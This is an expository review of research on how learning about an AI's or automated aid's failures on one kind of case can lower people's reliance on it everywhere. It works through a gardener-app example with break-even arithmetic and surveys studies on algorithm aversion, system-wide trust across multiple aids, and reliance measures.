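# How learning about an AI's specific failures can lower reliance on it everywhere

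## What it means for a local failure to lower reliance everywhere

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends an answer to each case and a person decides whether to accept it. Doctors who screen for breast cancer and banks that decide on loans already work this way. The models are seldom equally good at everything, and one may do very well on most cases but badly on a kind of case that its makers could describe in a sentence. The natural remedy is to tell users about this weakness, so that they can check the AI's recommendations on those cases and rely on them for the rest.

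In some experiments, users who learned about an AI's weak spot relied on it less for every kind of case, including the kinds it handles better than they do. The accuracy they lose on those cases can cancel out what they gain from knowing about the weak spot. In other experiments, reliance did not fall on other kinds of cases. Comparing these experiments requires shared terms and some arithmetic.

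### Regions, trust and reliance

A hypothetical gardener uses a phone app that labels each plant she photographs as a weed or a plant to keep. Over a season she photographs 400 plants. The app is right 95% of the time on the 320 grown plants and 45% of the time on the 80 seedlings, which is worse than tossing a coin. Judging by eye, she is right 75% of the time on both.

The seedlings are the app's *failure region*, a definable set of cases on which an AI is much less accurate than it is overall. The grown plants are its *strong region*, the remaining cases, on which the AI is more accurate than the user. If the app were right on 70% of grown plants, it would have no strong region for this gardener, and she would do well to ignore it there too. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, likewise ties the use of an automated aid to the difference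 between its reliability and that of the person working by hand.

It matters just as much that the failure is definable. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, there is no pattern to teach, and the best policy is to always follow the AI if it beats the user on average and never follow it otherwise. Only a systematic error gives the user a reason to treat one kind of case differently from another.

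*Trust* is the user's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the user does, such as following the AI's advice, handing it a task or paying to use it. The distinction goes back at least to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of earlier research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems. They argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a gardener who thinks poorly of her app may follow it anyway because she has no better idea what the plant is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users' questionnaire scores correlated only moderately (r = .425) with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which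 leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. A drop in trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that users have changed their behaviour.

People can rely on an AI too little or too much. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI's advice when following it would have given a better result, as when the app correctly labels a grown plant a weed but the gardener overrules it and leaves the plant standing. *Overreliance* is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, as when the app labels a lettuce seedling a weed and she pulls it up.

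Both definitions judge reliance by outcomes, an approach the literature has long disputed. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the common standard, by which people rely appropriately when they agree with an AI that is right and disagree with one that is wrong. But the app also errs on 16 of the 320 grown plants, and nothing the gardener can see distinguishes those 16 from the rest. If she follows the app on them, she overrelies by the common standard, even though following it was the better choice each time given what she could see. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the standard conflates wrong beliefs about how often the AI is right with bad choices on a given case in light of what one can see. Dzindolet and colleagues had earlier judged users against a rational decision-maker who relies on an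 aid whenever doing so is beneficial. Judging reliance region by region follows the same logic, because it depends on whether following the AI was the better policy for that kind of case.

### What a spreading loss of reliance costs

Suppose someone tells the gardener that the app is bad at seedlings. Her response may be *selective*, so that she stops following it on seedlings but carries on as before with grown plants. It may be *global*, so that she follows it less on both. Or she may not respond at all. A *global trust loss* is a fall in trust or reliance that extends to the strong region after the user learns of failures in the failure region. In Lee and See's terms, a person's trust has high functional specificity when it differs between a machine's separate functions and modes, and high resolution when large differences in what the machine can do produce large differences in trust.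 A gardener who responds globally applies a single opinion of the app to both seedlings and grown plants, when she needs a separate opinion for each.

If she always follows the app, she gets 85% of her plants right over the season (95% of four fifths plus 45% of one fifth). If she follows it on grown plants but judges seedlings herself, she gets 91%. If the only distinction she can make is between seedlings and grown plants, the lesson can add at most those six points.

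Most people land somewhere between the pure responses. Let *h* be the share of seedlings on which she overrides the app with her own judgement, and *g* the share of grown plants on which she does so, and suppose that within each group she overrides regardless of whether the advice happens to be right. Each override on a seedling raises her chance of being right by 30 points, and seedlings are a fifth of the total, which makes 0.06. Each override on a grown plant lowers it by 20 points, and grown plants are four fifths, which makes 0.16. So:

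accuracy = 0.85 + 0.06*h* − 0.16*g*

The gain disappears once *g* exceeds 0.375*h*. A gardener who has learned to overrule the app on 80% of seedlings would have been better off hearing nothing if she also overrules it on more than 30% of grown plants.

| Response to the lesson | Overrides on seedlings (*h*) | Overrides on grown plants (*g*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 85% |
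| Perfectly selective | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Mostly selective | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| Selective, with too much spread | 80% | 30% | 85% |
| Uniform, by half | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Gives up the app | 100% | 100% | 75% |

For the general case, let the failure region make up a share *p* of all cases. There the AI is right with probability *a* and the user with probability *u*. In the strong region the corresponding probabilities are *A* and *U*. Then:

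accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(*u* − *a*)*h* − (1 − *p*)(*A* − *U*)*g*

and the lesson breaks even at

*g* = *h* × *p*(*u* − *a*) / [(1 − *p*)(*A* − *U*)]

That fraction depends heavily on the size of the failure region. If seedlings were 5% of the gardener's plants and nothing else changed, the break-even point would drop from 0.375*h* to about 0.08*h*. Warning people about a rare failure therefore brings little benefit in the failure region, and even a small drop in reliance on the AI elsewhere outweighs it.

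If reliance falls uniformly, so that *g* equals *h*, the last two terms of the formula reduce to *h* times the difference in overall accuracy (the user's minus the AI's). Whenever the AI is more accurate overall, this product is negative, however bad the AI is in its failure region. For the gardener it is −0.10*h*, so overruling the app on 30% of all cases makes her final decisions three percentage points less accurate.

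Real users override some advice even before they are taught about the app's failures. Because the formula is linear, it also applies to changes in how often they do so. Suppose untaught gardeners overrule the app on 20% of both kinds of plant, and taught gardeners overrule it on 70% of seedlings and 30% of grown plants. The taught group gains three points on seedlings and loses 1.6 on grown plants, for a net gain of 1.4. An experimenter who looked only at final accuracy would call the lesson a success and miss that the loss on grown plants cancelled more than half of the gain on seedlings.

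Overall reliance is no better a guide, because it constrains accuracy only loosely. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds of cases, the final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject. Guo and colleagues build this into their framework by defining the reliance level as the probability that the user goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then split the user's shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. If the perfectly selective gardener's mistakes are independent of the app's, she follows the app in about 68% of their disagreements. Another gardener who followed it in a random 68% of disagreements would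 have exactly the right reliance level, but her accuracy would be about 82% instead of 91%, and the whole shortfall would be discrimination loss.

The assumption that people override blindly within a region is pessimistic. If a gardener can sometimes tell when the app is wrong, overriding it will do less damage on grown plants than the formula predicts, and might even help. Where an experiment reports accuracy in each region, that figure should replace the formula's estimate.

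### How much doubt the lesson justifies

Suppose the gardener knows from last season's records that the app is right on 85% of her plants, 340 out of 400, but doesn't know which kinds of plants it gets wrong. Her best estimate for any single plant is 85%. Then she learns that it gets only 36 of the 80 seedlings right. The other 304 correct answers must belong to the 320 grown plants, so her estimate for those should rise to 95%. The app made 60 errors in all, so the more of them were on seedlings, the fewer were on grown plants. In this situation, learning that the app does badly on seedlings should make her more confident in it on grown plants, and any fall in her reliance on it there is a mistake.

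Few users are in that situation, because few know the overall accuracy. Suppose she has just installed the app and thinks it is equally likely to be a good app, which is right on 95% of grown plants, or a poor one, which is right on 60%. Her estimate for grown plants is 77.5%, a little above her own 75%, so she follows it. Suppose also that 40% of good apps and 80% of poor apps are bad at seedlings. When she learns that this one is bad at seedlings, she should lower the probability that it is a good app from a half to a third. Her estimate for grown plants then drops to about 72%, which is below her own accuracy, so she is right to use her own eye on every plant until she learns more. If the app is in fact the good one, she is underrelying on it as measured by outcomes, but she made no error given the evidence she had.

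A fall in reliance in the strong region counts as overgeneralization only if it is larger than a careful reasoner would make on the same information. If the gardener's neighbour shows her ten of the app's answers and five are wrong, what she should conclude depends on how he chose them. If he drew them at random, she should doubt that the app is anywhere near 85% accurate, because an app that accurate would make five or more errors in only about one in a hundred samples of ten. If he deliberately picked five mistakes, the count gives her no information about how often the app fails. A user who doesn't know that the examples were hand-picked may reason sensibly from them and still become far too suspicious.

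A published accuracy figure does not always help the gardener either. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that an AI's accuracy on a fixed set of test cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on data of a different kind. The app's 85% holds only when one plant in five is a seedling. In a spring month when half of them are, its overall accuracy drops to 70%, below her own, even though its accuracy on seedlings and on other plants has not changed.

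Reliance can also fall in the strong region because the gardener can't reliably tell which plants are seedlings, even if she believes exactly what she has heard about the app. If she puts 15% of the plants in each group into the wrong one and applies the lesson faithfully, she will overrule the app on 15% of grown plants, and her accuracy will be just under 88%. Better pictures of seedlings would fix this, but reassurance about the app would not.

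### Testing for the spread

The seven groups of experiments below differ in almost every way, including the task and how users encountered the errors, so each needs the same test. The test compares users who were taught about the AI's failures with users who were not, on the same cases, separately in the failure region and the strong region. There is a global trust loss if taught users rely on the AI less in the strong region than untaught users do. Whether they also overgeneralized depends on what they knew about the AI's overall accuracy and their own, and on how the experimenters chose the errors they saw.

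An untaught group is necessary because reliance also changes without the lesson. People tire, get better at the task, or run into errors as they work, and if we only compared the same users before and after the lesson, we would attribute the effects of all these changes to the lesson. In the strong region, reliance should rise rather than stay the same if untaught users override good advice there and the lesson lets taught users infer that the AI is better on those cases than they had supposed.

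To measure reliance, experimenters usually have people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Only initial disagreements are informative, because when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer. Calculating this fraction for each region in both groups provides the measure needed for the test.

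Experimenters more often report a different pair of numbers, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, takes the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, takes the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the user kept their own answer. A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. If the gardener's mistakes and the app's are independent of each other, her 400 plants supply these cases:

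| | Gardener first wrong, app right (counts for RAIR) | Gardener first right, app wrong (counts for RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Grown plants | 76 | 12 |
| Seedlings | 9 | 33 |
| All plants | 85 | 45 |

If she switches to the app's answer on 51 of the 85, her RAIR is 60%. If she keeps her own answer on 36 of the 45, her RSR is 80%. With perfect scores on both, she would get 385 of the 400 plants right, since she and the app are both wrong on the other 15. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, because people have no way to recognize random errors and reject them.

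Both measures sort cases by whether the advice was right, so each one mixes cases from the two regions. The perfectly selective gardener follows the app on all 76 grown plants in the left-hand column and on none of the 9 seedlings, so her RAIR is 89%, down from 100% before the lesson, when she always followed the app. The drop looks like underreliance, but it occurs only because she rejects all of the app's advice on seedlings, including its 33 wrong answers. Another gardener who kept following the app on seedlings and overruled it on 9 of the 76 grown plants would also have an RAIR of 89%, but her drop would come from the strong region.

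Someone who rejects the same share of advice everywhere, regardless of its quality, has an RSR equal to that share and a RAIR equal to the remainder, so the two add up to 100%. If she becomes more suspicious everywhere, RAIR falls by as many points as RSR rises. The perfectly selective gardener's scores are 89% and 73%, which add up to 162%. It is therefore a bad sign if a lesson lowers RAIR but barely changes RSR, and an encouraging one if it raises RSR much more than it lowers RAIR. Neither pattern shows where the change happened, because a user may also have become better or worse at spotting wrong advice within a region.

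That leaves RAIR and RSR as a proxy, often the best available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. It found that ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, and that the field has not agreed on which measures to use. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance, the error that a global trust loss would produce. Studies still commonly split results by whether the advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, analyses trials with correct and incorrect advice separately. An experiment designed that way can show that people turned down good advice after a lesson. To show that they turned it down in the strong region, the experimenters must also have labelled each case by region before anyone saw it.

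## Seeing an algorithm err, and being told why it errs

Much of the evidence that people abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. Participants chose whether to bet on a person's forecasts or on those of a statistical model far simpler than current AI systems.

### Betting on the model or the human

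In three of the experiments, participants played an admissions officer who read the application data of real MBA students and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. In the other two, they estimated where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports.

Four of the experiments split participants at random into four groups. One group made practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus, the model's or their own. In Study 4, the choice was between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's.

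The model was the better bet in every group, since people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Control participants tended to bet on the model, while those who had watched it forecast mostly bet on the human. In all four experiments, people who had watched both forecasters were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The table gives the largest drop consistent with each reported test result. The true drop is within about a tenth of that figure if between 30% and 70% of the people in the comparison bet on the model.

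| Experiment | Model's average error | Human's average error | Largest possible drop in share betting on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (MBA, 361 people) | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 41 points |
| Study 3a (airlines, 410 people) | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 13 points |
| Study 3b (airlines, 1,036 people) | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
| Study 4 (MBA, another person's forecasts, 354 people) | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 24 points |

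The drop was smaller in the airline task, where the model's lead was much larger, so participants may have given some weight to the size of the lead. The comparison is loose because the airline participants came from an online labour market and bet on one forecast, while the MBA participants came to a university laboratory and bet on ten.

Across all five experiments, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. Among these people alone, the drop remains significant in three of the four experiments but not in Study 3a (p = .111).

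People who had seen the model err still seem to have thought too highly of it. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, and people who had watched both forecasters guessed 37%. The real figure, based on the bonuses the model would have earned, was about 18%, so seeing the model's errors made people's guesses more accurate. They also overestimated themselves, guessing 32% for their own forecasts when the real figure was about 14%. On average they still rated the model slightly above themselves, yet they were much less willing than the control group to bet on it.

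Participants who saw only the model's errors are weaker evidence of unreasonable behaviour. They had learned that the model was worse than they had supposed but had no such record for themselves, so betting on themselves was not clearly foolish given what they knew. Self-confidence also mattered in Study 2, where everyone watched both forecasters. Participants bet on the model less when forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth qualified for the bonus. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

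These experiments show that people stop using a better forecaster after seeing it err. They cannot show that distrust spreads from cases the model handles badly to cases it handles well, because the researchers picked the applicants and states at random and nobody described a kind of case on which the model did especially badly. Participants in the MBA task also had to bet on the model for all ten forecasts or for none, so someone who suspected that it misjudged applicants with unusual careers could not overrule it on those alone. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, so some of the aversion in the earlier experiments may have come from the all-or-nothing choice.

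### An explanation that raised reliance

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) had already tested what happens when people also learn why a machine errs. In its three studies, students at Cameron University had help from an automated aid as they judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, showed a camouflaged soldier.

The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation raised their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

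This result suggests that telling people about a machine's failures need not lower their reliance on it. One plausible reason is that an explanation gives people a narrower cause for the error, so they are less likely to conclude that the whole machine is faulty.

A careful reasoner would draw a similar distinction. The gardener in the earlier example has just installed her app and can't yet tell whether it is good (right on 95% of grown plants) or poor (right on 60%). We keep the earlier odds and also assume that an app that is bad at seedlings gets 55% of them wrong, while any other app does as well on seedlings as on grown plants.

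She now finds that the app has mislabelled one plant, picked at random from a garden where one plant in five is a seedling. If she can't tell whether it was a seedling, she should lower her probability that the app is good from 50% to about 18%. Her estimate of its accuracy on grown plants then falls from 77.5% to 66%. If she learns that the plant was a seedling, the probability falls only to about 32% and her estimate to 71%. Knowing the likely cause of an error can therefore justify a smaller loss of trust elsewhere.

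An explanation of why an aid errs can't justify relying on it more when more reliance isn't warranted, but the students' reliance rose in that case too. They seem to have taken the explanation as a reason to think better of the aid in general. This harms a user who is more accurate than the aid as much as a global loss of trust harms a user who is less accurate.

The studies also don't settle whether distrust spreads from the cases an AI gets wrong to other cases. They compared students who had an explanation with students who had seen errors without one, so the explanation may only have restored trust lost because of the errors. The reported effects are also for the aid as a whole, so students may have followed it more even on the slides where the explanation should have made them cautious. The experiments under "Naming the cases an AI gets wrong" address this question.

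### How much a single failure weighs

*Error salience* is how strongly an error stands out and stays in memory, regardless of how often errors occur. Both sets of experiments suggest that it matters. In the forecasting tasks, seeing the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the soldier task, the explanation changed how much weight students gave to the errors they had seen, even though the number of errors stayed the same.

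Researchers have to measure trust after every trial to find out how far one failure moves it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) did this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* with 75 people, who looked at 150 pictures and then took a 40-trial recognition test. In each trial, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they marked their trust in the aid on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

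Trust changed more after failures than after successes. Earlier work had found the same when failures were much rarer. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply at each of two faults.

This asymmetry may be rational, because when a machine is usually right, a failure is rarer than a success and carries more information. The gardener should raise her probability that the new app is good from 50% to 61% if it correctly labels a grown plant, and lower it from 50% to 11% if it mislabels one. The failure should therefore move her trust more than three times as far as the success.

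Other results from the recognition test are harder to justify in this way. Trust fell more after the aid failed if the participant's final answer was also wrong. The aid's recommendation was equally wrong in both cases, so the extra drop seems to reflect the error's consequences for the participant. Salience may not be the full explanation, because participants chose whether to follow the aid, and those who followed bad advice may have trusted it more beforehand and so had more trust to lose.

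Trust also depended on the participants' own answers. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first picked the wrong picture, and a wrong recommendation lowered it marginally more when the participant had first picked the right one. The second effect might be sensible if a picture that is easy for a person should also be easy for the aid, an issue discussed in "Failures on tasks that people find easy".

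Given the link to outcomes, a gardener who pulls up her lettuces on the app's advice may lose more trust in it than one who is taught about the same mistake in advance. But participants gave only one trust rating per trial, for the aid in general, so the experiment can't show whether the extra loss would be limited to advice about seedlings.

*Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis, found that false alarms lowered trust more than misses did. It also found that people often perceived an aid as less reliable than it was, as we would expect if people remember errors better than successes. Yet the MBA forecasters went on overestimating their model after watching it err. Memorable errors may therefore lower people's estimate of a machine's accuracy, or make them less willing to use a machine whose accuracy they still rate highly.

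A rival explanation of the forecasting results doesn't involve salience. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests that people take risks for exceptional accuracy. Human forecasts vary more in quality than algorithmic ones, and people may accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast to get a higher chance of a very good one.

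The 2015 data only partly fit this explanation. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Among the individual participants who held that view, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. A desire for perfect forecasts can't easily explain that difference, though it may contribute to people's general preference for human forecasters.

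### When algorithms are the norm

People may also judge a machine's errors harshly because they see the machine as a departure from normal practice. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this with two experiments on 1,199 people. The first, with 594 participants, described a college testing how well it could screen applicants. Given 100 old applications, the screener had to find the 30 from students who had failed to graduate, and it missed 16.

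Some participants read that the screener was a human admissions officer, and others read that it was an algorithm. The researchers independently varied whether they presented humans or algorithms as the conventional choice. They described the conventional screener as having done the job for ten years, by far the most common choice in the field, and essential to the system.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much continued use of the screener concerned them, both on scales from 1 to 6. The averages of the two ratings were:

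| | Algorithm erred | Human erred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the norm | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms are the norm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Making algorithms the norm cut the gap by more than half, mostly because people judged the human who made the same mistakes more harshly. Ratings of the algorithm's errors barely changed.

The framing had an especially strong effect on which kind of decision-maker participants recommended for the future. When algorithms were the norm, participants were even biased against humans who had erred. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since long and widespread use is weak evidence that a method works. Participants were also judging a story, with no forecasts of their own at stake. Still, the experiments are a reason not to assume that aversion measured in 2015 will be as strong on tasks that people now routinely give to AI.

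### Evidence that an algorithm learns

People can also give up on a machine after an error because they believe it will keep making the same one. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated human forecasters better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. People who saw evidence that an algorithm learns were more willing to trust and choose it. In some studies, the evidence was a performance record that improved over time. In others, the researchers changed only the algorithm's name, to one that suggested learning. They measured choices with real consequences as well as stated trust.

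An improving record is good evidence that an algorithm deserves more reliance. An app that identified 60% of plants correctly in its first month and 90% in its latest deserves more reliance now than one that stayed at 75%, even if their averages are the same. A name that suggests learning is much weaker evidence. If the algorithm does not learn after its release, such a name raises reliance without any gain in accuracy, much as the explanation in the soldier task raised reliance on aids that did not deserve it.

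Neither kind of evidence helps users distinguish the tasks an AI does well from those it does badly. A gardener who hears that her app is learning may trust it more on grown plants, which would reverse an overall loss of trust in the app. But she may also stop checking its advice on seedlings before that advice has improved.

Improvement may not restore trust if users don't notice it. *Most people don't trust automation*, an undated Dalhousie University blog post by one of the study's researchers, describes a 300-trial experiment in which an unreliable aid improved until it made no errors, yet participants' trust kept falling to the end. The researcher suggests that participants learned early to disregard the aid's recommendations and became less likely to check them. They also received no direct feedback on its performance. A loss of trust across all tasks could persist for the same reason.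 A gardener who no longer consults her app about grown plants gets no new evidence that it is good at them.

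## One unreliable warning aid among reliable ones

When one aid judges every slide or every applicant, its users have only one thing to trust or distrust. Researchers can study how distrust spreads by giving people several aids, making one faulty and watching how people treat the others. Aviation psychologists have run such experiments since 2009. Participants watch a panel of gauges for system failures, and each gauge has its own automated aid that recommends whether to treat that gauge as failing. The faulty aid's gauge is the failure region, and the other gauges are the strong region. Each aid has its own place on the screen, so participants always know which region they are in.

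### Two, four and eight gauges

The series began with Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), which later papers usually date to 2010. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues' *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016), participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with or ignore them.

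Keller and Rice wanted to know which of two strategies people use. With *component-specific trust*, a person judges each aid on its own record, so an unreliable aid doesn't affect trust in a perfect one. With *system-wide trust*, a person treats the aids as a unit, so one unreliable aid lowers trust in all of them. Someone who relied entirely on system-wide trust would treat a perfect aid and a 75% reliable aid as if both were 87.5% reliable. The results favoured system-wide trust, because the unreliable aid lowered trust in the perfect one.

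There were good reasons for caution. The sample was small and came from one university, and the faulty aid made up half the system because there were only two gauges. Participants also had to fly an aircraft, which may have left them too busy to track each aid's reliability separately.

Rice and Geels (2010) answered some of these doubts by dropping the flying task and using four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. Distrust still spread, and *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) reports that it did so even among participants who had accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability. This is strong evidence of overgeneralization. The gardener with a newly installed app could reasonably take its errors on seedlings as a sign that it was poor in general, but a person who knows that an aid is 100%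 reliable learns nothing about it from another aid's mistakes. Distrusting the perfect aids would be reasonable only if participants didn't believe the figures.

*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable, and measured how often participants agreed with each aid. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but agreement rates still followed a largely system-wide pattern. As in the gardener example, overall performance can improve even when people do worse on the cases that the machine handles well.

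The largest panel had eight gauges. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the experiment in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), and Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice summarized the design in a conference paper that year, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. The first of the eight aids was 70% reliable and the other seven never erred. A test for global trust loss needs a group that has not learned of any failure, and the experiment had one in a comparison condition where all eight aids were perfect. Distrust of the unreliable aid spread to the other seven, although the eight together were right more than 96% of the time.

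Spread also costs more when there are more good aids to distrust. Suppose that an operator reads any gauge correctly 80% of the time without help, that one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, and that every gauge needs attention equally often. If she rejects everything the faulty aid recommends, the earlier break-even formula gives the share of good advice she can reject before she would have done better to follow every aid:

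| Number of aids | Average reliability | Share of perfect aids' advice she can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 17% |
| 8 | 96.25% | 7% |

People who distrust an aid may still agree with it after checking the gauge, which takes longer but does not reduce accuracy. The literature review in Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, lists slower responses, more checking and worse performance among the effects of system-wide trust. It also describes a 2011 flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust made people perform worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones.

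Lopez and colleagues use "system-wide trust" for any loss of trust that spreads from an unreliable component to the others, however small. They also describe a study by Walliser and colleagues (2016), in which feedback on every component stopped participants from trusting all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the others somewhat. The term therefore covers both a slight drop in trust and a complete collapse, even though on an eight-gauge panel the slight drop might leave the operator better off and the collapse would not.

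### False alarms and misses

A warning aid can raise a *false alarm*, warning when nothing is wrong, which gives an operator reason to doubt its warnings. It can also *miss* a problem by failing to warn, which gives the operator reason to doubt that all is well when the aid is silent.

Suppose a gauge fails on 50 of 100 trials and its warning aid is 70% reliable. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid warns 80 times and is right on 50 of them, and nothing is wrong on the 20 trials without a warning. The operator should check for a failure when the aid warns and can safely skip the check when it doesn't. If all 30 errors are misses, the aid warns only 20 times and is right every time, but the gauge has failed on 30 of the 80 trials without a warning. The operator should then act on every warning and check for a failure when there is none.

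Researchers call acting on a warning *compliance* and doing nothing in the absence of a warning *reliance*. We use "reliance" more broadly, so we will call the second behavior *reliance on silence*. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* cites research suggesting that false alarms and misses work through independent processes, with one kind of trust for signals and another for their absence. If so, false alarms should mostly damage compliance, and misses should mostly damage reliance on silence.

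The eight-gauge experiment does not fit this division. Tunstall and colleagues report that the effects of both errors spread to the perfect aids, and that the effects of false alarms spread more on both measures. Participants became less willing to accept a perfect aid's silence because a different aid had given false alarms. This reluctance would be hard to justify even towards the faulty aid, since its silences were all correct in the false-alarm condition.

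A possible explanation is that false alarms are more salient than misses. A false alarm interrupts the operator and makes her check a gauge that turns out to be fine, while she may not notice a miss. The gardener's app makes a similar false alarm when it labels a lettuce as a weed, and a similar miss when it labels a weed as a plant to keep. If the gauge results carry over, false alarms about lettuces would reduce the gardener's use of the app on other plants more than the same number of missed weeds, even if the missed weeds did more harm to the garden.

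### Where distrust stayed with the part that failed

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), published long before the gauge experiments, reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated process plant whose components they could run automatically or by hand. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but it did not spread to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

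Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly lowered operators' trust in it, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Their trust ratings closely matched their behaviour, as they used the automation they trusted and took over by hand from the automation they distrusted. Distrust was therefore probably contained in how they ran the plant as well as in their questionnaire answers.

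FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed, but the result does not contradict the containment. That attempt, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting human-machine trust*, tested a different finding, that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability and last on predictability. Faith turned out not to be the best predictor of overall trust. The containment also has some support from Lee and Moray's pasteurization-plant experiments of 1992 and 1994, in which one of three subsystems occasionally failed and trust in it could change without trust in the others changing.

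Distrust spread across the gauges but not across the plants, probably because the aids on a gauge panel all do the same job, whereas the parts of a plant do different jobs. Differences in appearance alone seem to matter less. In another experiment that Lopez and colleagues review, Kluck and colleagues (2018) had participants find targets with four drones. For half of the participants, the drones differed in colour, wing shape and size, but distrust spread among them as it did among identical drones. Participants could presumably tell the drones apart but still thought of them as the same kind of thing.

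In Atchley's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in both appearance and function. When the automation in a task involving animals became less reliable, trust fell only for that task. We would expect this if people generalize between parts that do related work. But Atchley acknowledges that coding faults in another task, which involved dials, compromised the findings, so the thesis adds little to the evidence from the older plant experiments.

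Experience may also help keep distrust of one aid from spreading to others. Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, where they monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, reports that the faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and capabilities made no detectable difference. But with 13 pilots, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if it was large, about 0.85 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a moderate drop, and Lyons called for replication.

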